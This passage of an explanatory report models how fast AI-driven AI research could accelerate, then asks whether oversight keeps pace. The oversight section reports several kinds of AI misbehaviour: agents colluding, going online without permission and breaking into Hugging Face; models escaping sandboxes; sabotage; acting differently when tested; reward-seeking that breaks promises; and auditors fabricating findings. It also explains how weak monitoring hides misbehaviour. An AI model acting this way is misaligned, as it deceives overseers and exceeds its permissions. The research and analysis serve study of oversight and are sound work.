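The value of 6.5 depends on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability exactly as extra compute does. If some algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, improving them on a fixed stock of chips would raise capability less, which would also raise the threshold.

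The last row reverses the conclusion. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. That gain would fall short again if labour is only a third of research effort. The evidence therefore suggests the loop is still too weak, but the margin is smaller than the uncertainty about efficiency growth alone.

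### Why the loop could still cross it

The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, but whether the loop accelerates depends on the gain from the next point. If the first 8 points together raised productivity by only 20 per cent, the other 8 must have raised it 3.3-fold to reach a fourfold gain overall, or about 15 per cent a point. The same fourfold gain is therefore consistent with a loop that is well below the threshold or one that has just reached it.

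Cunningham and colleagues think the value of each point has been rising. GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4 helped researchers far more than GPT-2's improvements over GPT-1 did. One likely reason is that an agent saves more time when it can finish a whole task than when a person has to check every step. OpenAI's success rates are consistent with this.

If the polls at Anthropic were accurate, the latest gains would be close to the threshold. At an r of 1, productivity has to double for every 4.5 points. OpenAI's models gain that much in a little over three months, and Anthropic's staff reported a doubling within a few months. But METR gave those answers little weight, and the staff were describing their own output, not the company's total research effort.

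Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate g that doesn't rely on opinions about productivity. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how much research effort depends on it. So g equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by the percentage increase in AI researchers that would be worth as much as one extra index point. Rough estimates put that increase at 15 to 30 per cent. For g to reach the threshold, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of all research spending if the figure is 30 per cent, and essentially all of it if the figure is 15 per cent.

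Companies are probably well short of that because experiments use so much compute, but the share is rising quickly. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September, and the heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000 worth. This method also has a weakness, because the 15 to 30 per cent figure comes from a 2023 study of much older systems.

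### What the laboratories could publish

AI companies already hold most of the data needed to narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues particularly want to know how much compute went into each model since 2024, how companies split research spending between people, experiments, and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produced. The compute figures would show how fast efficiency is growing, and so whether the threshold is nearer 7 or 15 per cent. The spending breakdown would improve the estimate of r and allow a direct check on g.

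OpenAI has informally started on the last of these by asking researchers where the main ideas behind its models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, researchers who worked on initial training credited people with every key idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Those who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. If companies asked the same questions about every model and defined a key idea the same way, the answers would show whether AI was taking over the part of research it currently does worst.

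Companies have reasons for keeping some of this secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement about the company's cuts to METR's report that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable objection to publishing training methods, but a weaker one to publishing a few totals, such as the share of research spending that goes on running AI. McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

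A company could measure the value of the next index point directly by giving a new model to a random half of its research teams several weeks before the others. It would keep each team's compute the same and have reviewers judge the teams' progress without knowing which had the model. If the new model scored two points higher than the old one, the teams with it would need to make about a third more progress than the others for the gain to reach 15 per cent a point.

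## How the time per cycle limits an explosion

A better training method helps research only after a company has trained a model with it, tested the model and put it to work. But the growth equation assumes that every small gain helps immediately, as do the earlier calculations in which infinitely many doublings fit into a few years. Ord found that when each turn of the loop takes time, singular growth is much harder to achieve than those calculations suggest.

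### Faster than exponential but always finite

The earlier example of growth between exponential and singular was dA/dt = A log A. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which rises with A. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2 and 1.1 million at t = 3.

To find out whether a curve reaches infinity, add up the time it needs for each small gain. If A improves at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb takes

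t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

With f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the total time is 1, as before. With f(A) = A log A, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity. This would make little difference in practice, because A still passes 10^100 before t = 6.

Ord suggests one way that growth could be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. This could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rises with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, because they learn a little from one another. Crowding or harder ideas could easily make growth slower than this. So as long as feedback is continuous, only a narrow range of processes grow this way.

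### Infinitely many cycles in a finite time

The range becomes much wider when feedback comes in cycles. If each cycle adds A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million in the fifth cycle. But if every cycle takes the same time, A never becomes infinite, however large the gains. Only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

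Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up without limit.

The first condition is necessary because otherwise only finitely many cycles finish before any given date. The second is necessary because infinitely many gains can have a finite sum, as in 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⋯. If both conditions hold, infinitely many cycles finish by some date, and their gains raise A past every level.

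Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Ord compares two extreme processes. In one, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each cycle multiplies A by 2^A. Those times add up to infinity, though very slowly, so there is no singularity. In the other, the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01, which shrinks very slightly faster than 1/n, so the total time is finite and there is a singularity.

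But the process without the singularity is far more explosive. If A starts at 1 and the first cycle takes a year, it raises A to a 620-digit number in just over two years. The singular process takes about 100 years to reach infinity, and after 99 of them A has risen by only about 415. So whether growth is singular is a poor guide to its speed over any period people care about.

The doubling time of A also differs from the generation time. Suppose that each cycle takes a year and successive cycles multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from a year to six months, three months and six weeks, but the generation time stays at a year, so there is no singularity. Falling doubling times mean only that growth is faster than exponential.

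### A floor under the cycle

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple way for generation times to shrink. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and AI takes over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast and need one year for the next. The doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years and so on, so infinitely many would finish within four years.

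If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to change over, the rate levels off at four doublings a year after 3.75 years.

| Year | Speed with no floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | | 512 |
| 6 | | 8,192 |

The minimum cycle time prevents a singularity, but growth is still 16-fold every year. With a minimum of one month, growth would settle at about 4,000-fold a year.

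The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speeds don't need to double each time for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the cycles take 2, 0.5, 0.22 and 0.125 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total is infinite. Both versions leave out the growing amounts of labour and money that faster chips have required.

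Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some cycles take decades, such as replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Improving pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but Ord expects such quick improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

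Ord therefore thinks that growth will probably go through four phases. At first, people do the research and A grows exponentially. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off. In an invented example where each cycle improves A by 50 per cent, A grows 1.5-fold a year with yearly cycles and about 130-fold a year with monthly cycles.

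The example assumes that a month-long cycle achieves as much as a year-long one, which is doubtful. If people divided a year's work into twelve pieces, each piece would bring a gain of about 4 per cent, and growth would hardly change. Shorter cycles speed up growth only if AI does the same work faster.

An explosion might stop well below the limits of intelligence. Even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what some other design could do with the same compute. Training data might lack information that nobody has written down. A system might also become too complex to improve further. Explosions that started from different designs could therefore stop at different levels of capability.

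### When the measure goes to infinity

Whether growth looks exponential depends partly on the scale. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line for decades, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. The same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because when a number goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

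Some measures can still reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. If an AI's success rate on one kind of task rises from 99 per cent to 99.9, then 99.99 and finally 100, the average number of tasks between failures goes from 100 to 1,000, then 10,000, then infinity. The AI is then perfectly reliable at that kind of task but may still be poor at others.

Ord says METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, has a similar property. A system with an infinite time horizon would do flawless work on tasks like those in METR's tests, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience. Unlimited efficiency, by contrast, would amount to unlimited compute, though that might not help much with work that no computer can score.

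Measurements over a limited period can't show that a singularity is coming, because the outcome depends on the rest of the curve. For example, suppose A grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, A would rise about 310-fold in a year but would never become infinite, though many people would expect a singularity from the first three months. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but also wants to know how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

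Ord does not think that ruling out singular growth would make the research loop safe. If AI made all AI research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress without changing the shape of the growth curve.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Ord's theorem concerns the most extreme kind of growth. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks a more practical question: does a small extra gain in capability lead to a larger or a smaller gain in the next cycle? The answer depends on a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

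R = χa / σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, and χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate, σ (sigma), is how much harder the gain makes further progress. An extra gain grows from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

Suppose that a gain in capability could make research 3 per cent more productive, but only half of that benefit is realised. If the same gain makes further progress 2 per cent harder, R is 1.5/2, or 0.75. If the company then improves its testing and deployment so that 80 per cent of the benefit is realised, R rises to 1.2 and the loop crosses the threshold, even though the models themselves have not improved.

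If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and none of the benefit is lost, Jones's equation implies that R equals r, the returns to research. Burtsev's threshold is then the familiar threshold on r with a delay added.

Progress can be fast without being self-amplifying. If a company doubles its spending, it may progress twice as fast, but it also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so in Burtsev's basic model R stays the same. Self-amplification can also begin without anyone noticing. Suppose an extra gain would fade by about two-thirds in a year if AI did not contribute to research. With R at 1.05 and a delay of six months, the gain would instead grow by about 3 per cent a year, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary progress on any benchmark.

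Burtsev also simulates the whole path to a fixed limit on capability, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) set at halfway to the limit and superintelligence at four-fifths of the way. The table shows three of the runs. The peak values of R follow from Burtsev's equations.

| Highest R on the path | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
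| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the middle run, R falls back below 1 before AGI arrives, but the brief period of amplification and the feedback around it still shorten the later gap by 60 years. In another run, R never exceeds 0.2, and feedback still cuts the gap from 72 years to 53. Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys and chose the strength of feedback to illustrate different cases, so none of these times is a forecast. The runs do show that whether R is slightly above or below 1 makes less difference than the word "threshold" suggests.

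Amplification in the model is always temporary, because σ rises without bound and R falls towards zero as capability nears the limit of the current approach. A breakthrough such as a new architecture can move the limit outward and start another episode of amplification. Shortages of chips or power can delay the use of more capable systems, but they don't change R.

### How delay caps the rate

Even when R is well above 1, the delay limits how fast an extra gain can grow. The highest possible rate is

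ln R / τ

where τ (tau) is the time between an improvement and its effect on research. For R = 1.5, the limit is about 0.8 a year with a delay of six months and 1.6 a year with a delay of three. The reason is that each turn of the loop can multiply the gain by at most 1.5. A six-month delay allows two turns a year, so the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. Additional compute can bring the loop closer to this limit but not past it.

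The next table gives the largest possible growth of an extra gain in one year.

| R | Six-month delay | Three-month delay | One-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4-fold | 2.1-fold | 9-fold |
| 1.5 | 2.3-fold | 5-fold | 130-fold |
| 2 | 4-fold | 16-fold | 4,096-fold |

If r stays constant after full automation, the same limit applies in the long run to the pace of progress, measured in doublings of efficiency a year. At Forethought's median r of 1.2, a six-month delay would limit the rise in pace to about 40 per cent a year. Growth would be faster than exponential but would not become infinite in a finite time, consistent with Ord's result for cycles of fixed length.

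Research has many delays, and the short ones can raise the limit. Suppose that R is 1.5, with 0.7 coming from gains that help almost at once, such as better tools, and 0.8 from gains that must wait six months for a new model. Under Burtsev's equation, an extra gain can then grow 2.7-fold every six months, rather than the 1.5-fold possible if every gain took six months, because the quick loops magnify the gains from the slow ones. If the quick gains alone contributed more than 1 to R, the six-month delay would no longer set a limit. Much therefore depends on whether Ord is right that quick improvements soon run out.

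### Laboratories that amplify one another

Burtsev's threshold can apply to a group of companies as well as to one. Suppose that an extra gain of 1 unit at a laboratory leads to 0.7 units in its own next cycle. On its own, the laboratory's gain shrinks to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. Now add a second laboratory like it, and suppose that each also picks up 0.4 units from every unit the other gains, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. If both start with 1 unit, each has 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units after one cycle, then 1.21, then 1.33. Neither laboratory's own loop amplifies, but the pair does. (The 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the table of gains, as with software and chips.)

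In Burtsev's simulations, an open group of three laboratories gets from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three laboratories that share little take 6.1 years, although they put in a quarter more effort and have a shorter delay. These numbers are illustrative too, and nobody has measured how much laboratories gain from one another's advances. But evidence that one company's own loop is below the threshold would not show that the industry's loop is also below it.

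### How long a cycle takes now

Pre-training a large model takes months. According to a comment from Epoch AI under the forum post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, recent large runs often took up to 90 days, as with Meta's Llama 3. Later stages of training can be much quicker. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports single reinforcement learning runs that took 16 to 44 hours on models with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters.

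Using less compute doesn't always save much time. For the language model in *EngGPT2* (2026), pre-training took about 23 days, an intermediate stage 7, and post-training, which includes fine-tuning, about 10. Post-training used less than 2 per cent of the total chip time but a quarter of the calendar time.

The full delay also includes the time spent finding the improvement and preparing to use it. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports Kavukcuoglu as saying that the gains in Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 came largely from bets the company had made six or seven months earlier. This is an interview remark, but it is the closest thing available to a figure for the whole cycle at a leading company.

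New models come out more often than that. According to Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 18 November, about two months after GPT-6 Astra. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, found that the average gap between main releases from seven companies fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in the first half of 2026. With seven companies, an 8-day gap means each one releases a model about every eight weeks on average.

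Gaps between releases can be much shorter than generation times because projects overlap. If a company starts a new model every two months and each takes six months to finish, it releases a model every two months, but lessons from one release still take six months to reach a later one. Segreto's figures are therefore weak evidence that the research loop itself has sped up as much as releases have.

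Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a run started later, with better algorithms and chips, could overtake them. If the trend at the time continued, the longest runs would reach that limit around 2027.

The same reasoning implies that if progress sped up, companies would have good reason to shorten their runs, well before progress approached a singularity. In a simple version of the calculation, the best length for a run is 1 divided by the combined growth rate of algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI's figures of 3-fold and 1.35-fold a year give 8.6 months, which matches its estimate. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about one month.

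### Ways to shorten it

The simplest method is to use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, it would have to double a sixth time, and that doubling would go entirely into shorter runs. If one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the number to two, so it slows the fastest explosions most.

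That estimate assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also ran a rough simulation in which full automation arrives while training still takes 100 days. In one case, retraining lengthened the explosion from 5 months to 16, or to 10 if training initially took 30 days. The model sets no minimum for training time and ends when capability reaches infinity, so a real minimum would make the last part of the explosion longer. The early months of the simulation are more informative, and they suggest that the length of training runs when automation arrives could matter a great deal.

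Developers can also train on more chips at once, but this works only up to a point. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that training and experiments contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. Adding researchers can't remove these steps either, just as no number of new engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes.

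Trammell thinks much then depends on how quickly the limit on parallel research rises. If it rises at least as fast as AI labour, the usual forecasts of an explosion still hold. If it rises more slowly than AI labour but faster than AI technology itself, an explosion still happens, but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

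Companies can also avoid retraining. Eth and Davidson expect that workarounds could keep the loop accelerating even though training from scratch takes months. Forethought mentions fine-tuning, better tools and more efficient ways to run finished models, and thinks large gains of this kind could allow a very fast takeoff. Google DeepMind researchers are also trying to save time on experiments. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* describes their Dream-RSI system, which builds simulators from records of past searches so that agents can try thousands of search strategies without repeating expensive experiments.

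Companies have so far reported uneven time savings. Google's AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, but cut total training time by only about 1 per cent, or less than a day in a 90-day run. At OpenAI, agents have cut some work on experimental tools from several days to one, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*. OpenAI notes that a failure at any step, from designing an improvement to adding it to the main training run, can hold up the whole loop.

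Safety work can also lengthen a cycle. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. A two-week pause in every cycle would lengthen a six-month cycle by about 8 per cent and a one-month cycle by nearly half, so companies with one-month cycles would be under much more pressure to skip the pause.

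A full cycle of about a month seems possible if AI speeds up every step, since post-training already takes days and faster progress makes shorter pre-training worthwhile. Nothing in the evidence suggests that cycles could shrink towards zero, so singular growth is unlikely. But at an r of 1.2, the pace could grow at most 9-fold in a year with one-month cycles, compared with 1.4-fold with six-month cycles.

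The delay in each cycle also makes the feedback loop harder to observe. METR points out that capability trends show AI's contribution to research only after that contribution has reached a finished model. If that takes six months, benchmark scores reflect how useful AI was to researchers six months earlier. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

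Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The useful figure would be the time from discovering an improvement to first doing research with a model that contains it. Outsiders can't work this out from release dates, but a company could calculate it from its own records.

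## Whether oversight is keeping pace

Companies can count only the misbehaviour they detect, so every published figure combines two unknowns:

observed rate = true rate × share detected

If the observed rate of misbehaviour falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the AI may be misbehaving half as often, or the company's checks may be catching half as much of the misbehaviour.

By most recent measures, the observed rate of misbehaviour is falling. EleutherAI cites figures from OpenAI's monitors, which read models' written reasoning in ordinary use and flagged deception about 4.8 per cent of the time for o3 and 1.6 per cent for the later GPT-5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems.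 A model could solve most of the tasks only by going outside the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Poorer detection can't easily explain a drop that large, because Anthropic built the sandbox and knew what to look for.

Counts based on a model's written reasoning are easier to distort. If training penalises a model for discussing shortcuts, it may discuss them less without taking fewer. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts it discussed would then think its conduct had improved.

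Tests can also exaggerate misbehaviour. According to EleutherAI, Google DeepMind's audits found Gemini models sabotaging 2 to 3 per cent of simulated coding and research tasks, but only a fraction of a per cent when the scenarios were more natural.

### Newer audits of the same models

Auditing the same model in different ways is one way to separate how a model behaves from how much an audit detects. EleutherAI did this using the model cards Anthropic publishes with new models. The cards score both new and older models with Petri, a tool in which one AI probes another across many scenarios. Scores run from 1 to 10, and higher is worse. On any one card, newer models tend to score better than older ones. But EleutherAI found that the same older model's score tended to get worse from one card to the next.

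The older model hadn't changed, so its scores must have risen because the audit did. This fits EleutherAI's prediction that better tools uncover misbehaviour that earlier tools missed. However, Anthropic also changed the AI judge on each card, and a stricter judge would raise the scores without finding anything new. EleutherAI also had to read the scores off bar charts, to within 0.1 or 0.2 of a point. The check is therefore decent evidence that early scores were too low, but it doesn't measure how much the first audits missed.

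Auditing an older model can't show whether oversight is keeping pace, because audits can get steadily better at finding that model's faults while falling behind on the newest models. EleutherAI expects detection to be weakest for leading models doing tasks they have only just become able to do.

### Misbehaviour as a warning sign

An imperfect count of misbehaviour could still give useful warning. EleutherAI tested this in its simulations, counting an outcome as good if the uncooperative share of AI labour stays below 10 per cent, which happens in 35 per cent of runs. The table shows how the chance of a good outcome depends on how the observed rate of misbehaviour compares with today's level of about 2.5 per cent. Parity is the point where AI contributes as much to AI development as people do.

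| Observed rate | Chance of ending well, judged at parity | Judged when AI contributes five times as much as people |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than today | 60% | 79% |
| Higher than today | 29% | 22% |

These figures imply that the rate at parity is higher than today's in about four-fifths of runs. It is higher in roughly two-thirds of the runs that end well and nearly nine-tenths of those that end badly. The test therefore misses few bad runs but gives many false alarms. A government that halted AI development whenever the observed rate rose above today's level would often do so unnecessarily.

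A sudden rise in uncooperative behaviour can serve as a warning because AI has to do some work before it can weaken the checks on it. If checks catch only one case in ten and the true rate suddenly jumps from 5 to 50 per cent, the observed rate jumps from 0.5 to 5 per cent, which is hard to miss. If the true rate rises slowly, the checks have time to weaken as behaviour worsens, so the observed rate may barely move.

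A clean record is therefore no guarantee that development will end well. For every simulated run that ends well, EleutherAI found one that ends badly but whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely. In an extreme example, the true rate is already near 40 per cent, but checks catch only about 7 per cent of cases, so the observed rate is about the same as today's. EleutherAI thinks checks catch far more than that, between 30 and 90 per cent of cases. But it bases that range on artificial monitoring tests and on how often organisations detect their own security breaches, neither of which closely resembles AI research.

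A bad record is more informative. If a company observes misbehaviour in 20 per cent of tasks and the findings are genuine, the true rate is at least 20 per cent, however poor its checks are. The percentages in the table are less reliable because they depend on the same loose assumptions as EleutherAI's forecast.

### Incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. Chan and colleagues report that the agents worked together, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

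Counts of incidents are a poor measure of the trend. They rise when companies run more agents or become more open, and recent months may look quiet only because investigations are unfinished. But an incident can show that an earlier assessment was too confident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Over the same months, Anthropic's sandbox test showed large improvements from one model to the next.

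### Models that recognise tests

Good test results mean less if a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic also looks for such suspicions inside the model, where they may influence a choice without appearing in its writing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge found awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post reasonably criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of how the awareness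 changed the model's behaviour. The audit results would need only a small correction if it made the model slightly more careful, but they would be nearly worthless if it accounted for most of the good behaviour.

A small outside experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In an environment that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which reports the experiment, calls its results very tentative. The work took a couple of days and covered only one artificial environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the added line, so recognising an announced test can't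 fully explain its better scores.

Models can also behave worse when they know they are being tested. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic study in which researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but it still refused to help ordinary users with harmful requests. It agreed to such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. A test that looked like a graded exercise would therefore have overstated how badly this model behaved elsewhere. Evaluators can't correct for test awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real use than in tests.

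### Pleasing the grader

Models learn many of their skills through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores their attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what the developer wants, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour looks the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

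To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained one copy of a model on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

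| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend, of varying strength, across 14 coding evaluations. The versions came from a training run without safety training, so the numbers don't measure the behavior of the o3 that OpenAI released.

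If models that seek graders' approval become common, audits lose much of their value, because an audit is another form of grading. Such a model will tend to score well, and its score reveals little about how it behaves where nobody is checking or where the grader makes mistakes. Safety training may not solve the problem either, since it might only teach the model what graders reward in more situations.

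The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This was a student's course project on a different model with different training, so it does not contradict the o3 result, but it does limit how far that result generalises.

### How unrewarded traits spread

Training can also strengthen traits that no grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to replace verbal arguments about whether training encourages misbehaviour with quantities researchers can test.

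*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, for a process that copies behaviour in proportion to its reward, it is

change in how common a trait is = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

The covariance is positive if responses with the trait tend to receive more reward than responses without it, whether or not the trait caused the higher reward. The paper's toy simulation rewarded only the quality of an action and varied how strongly another trait correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. The paper then reports tests of the equation on small language models.

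Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's answers exaggerate their results, and that these answers score 1.2 points on average while the others score 1. They may score higher only because the model exaggerates most on problems it solves well. The covariance between exaggeration and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. Dividing this by the average reward of 1.02 shows that one round of training raises the share of exaggerated answers by about 1.8 percentage points. If the rewards stay the same, the share reaches about 41 per cent after ten rounds and 81 per cent after twenty. Nobody intended to reward exaggeration, and an audit after the first round would probably not have detected the change.

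Reinforcement learning can't spread a trait that never appears in the model's responses, even if responses showing it would have scored well. Removing a trait before this training begins is therefore much more effective than reducing it, but confirming that the trait is gone requires being able to detect it, and that ability is in doubt.

More varied training may favour reward-seeking, because working out what the grader will reward helps on nearly every task, while a habit that suits one kind of task is useless on others. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a mathematical toy model, finds that sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. This could become a serious problem because companies are using more reinforcement learning on more kinds of task, but a toy model can't establish how much diversity it would take in practice.

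The same kind of spread can be useful. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on dozens of tests unlike anything in that training, including tests of deception and cheating, and became harder to steer towards harm. The results are encouraging because nobody can train against every fault individually. They would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had shown that the model behaved equally well in situations it didn't recognise as tests.

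### AI that helps with oversight

AI can already do some safety research. In the Anthropic experiment on supervising stronger models with weaker ones, agents did much better than two human researchers. Chan and colleagues cite it as a case where AI beat experts, but also say that using AI reliably for oversight remains unsolved and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

Auditing is a more direct test of whether AI can strengthen oversight. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to find hidden behaviour that the researchers had planted in other models. Its audits scored 72.7 for quality, compared with 68.0 for those of the much stronger Opus 4.6, and it almost never raised a false alarm. If a small, cheap model can do this work, companies can afford many more audits, perhaps even the threefold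 increase in monitoring required in EleutherAI's model.

In their first two attempts, Rosu and Wang rewarded the auditor for finding worrying behaviour, and it learned to fabricate alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. They fixed this by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including target models with nothing to find. An AI overseer can therefore pick up the same bad habits from training as the systems it oversees. The researchers caught these habits because they had planted the faults in the target models and knew the right answers, an advantage no auditor of a real model has. They also cite a recent benchmark on which the auditing systems that companies use largely failed against models trained to resist them.

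When an AI writes a mathematical proof, a simple program can check every step, so people don't need to trust the AI. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. This work used to be extremely slow. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

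Proofs could make the software around AI much safer, including the sandboxes meant to contain it. But they cover only properties that someone has stated precisely, and people still have to check that the stated property is the one they want. Nobody has defined "this model is honest" precisely enough to prove it. Proofs therefore help less with properties like honesty, where oversight most needs help, than with ordinary software.

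Companies have also begun to give outsiders internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to its employees', and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Outsiders with this access can examine internal incidents and unreleased models, and they have less reason than the company to want a favorable audit. Six people can't read the output of thousands of agents, so they contribute mainly by checking whether the company's own methods work.

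### Old and new audits on old and new models

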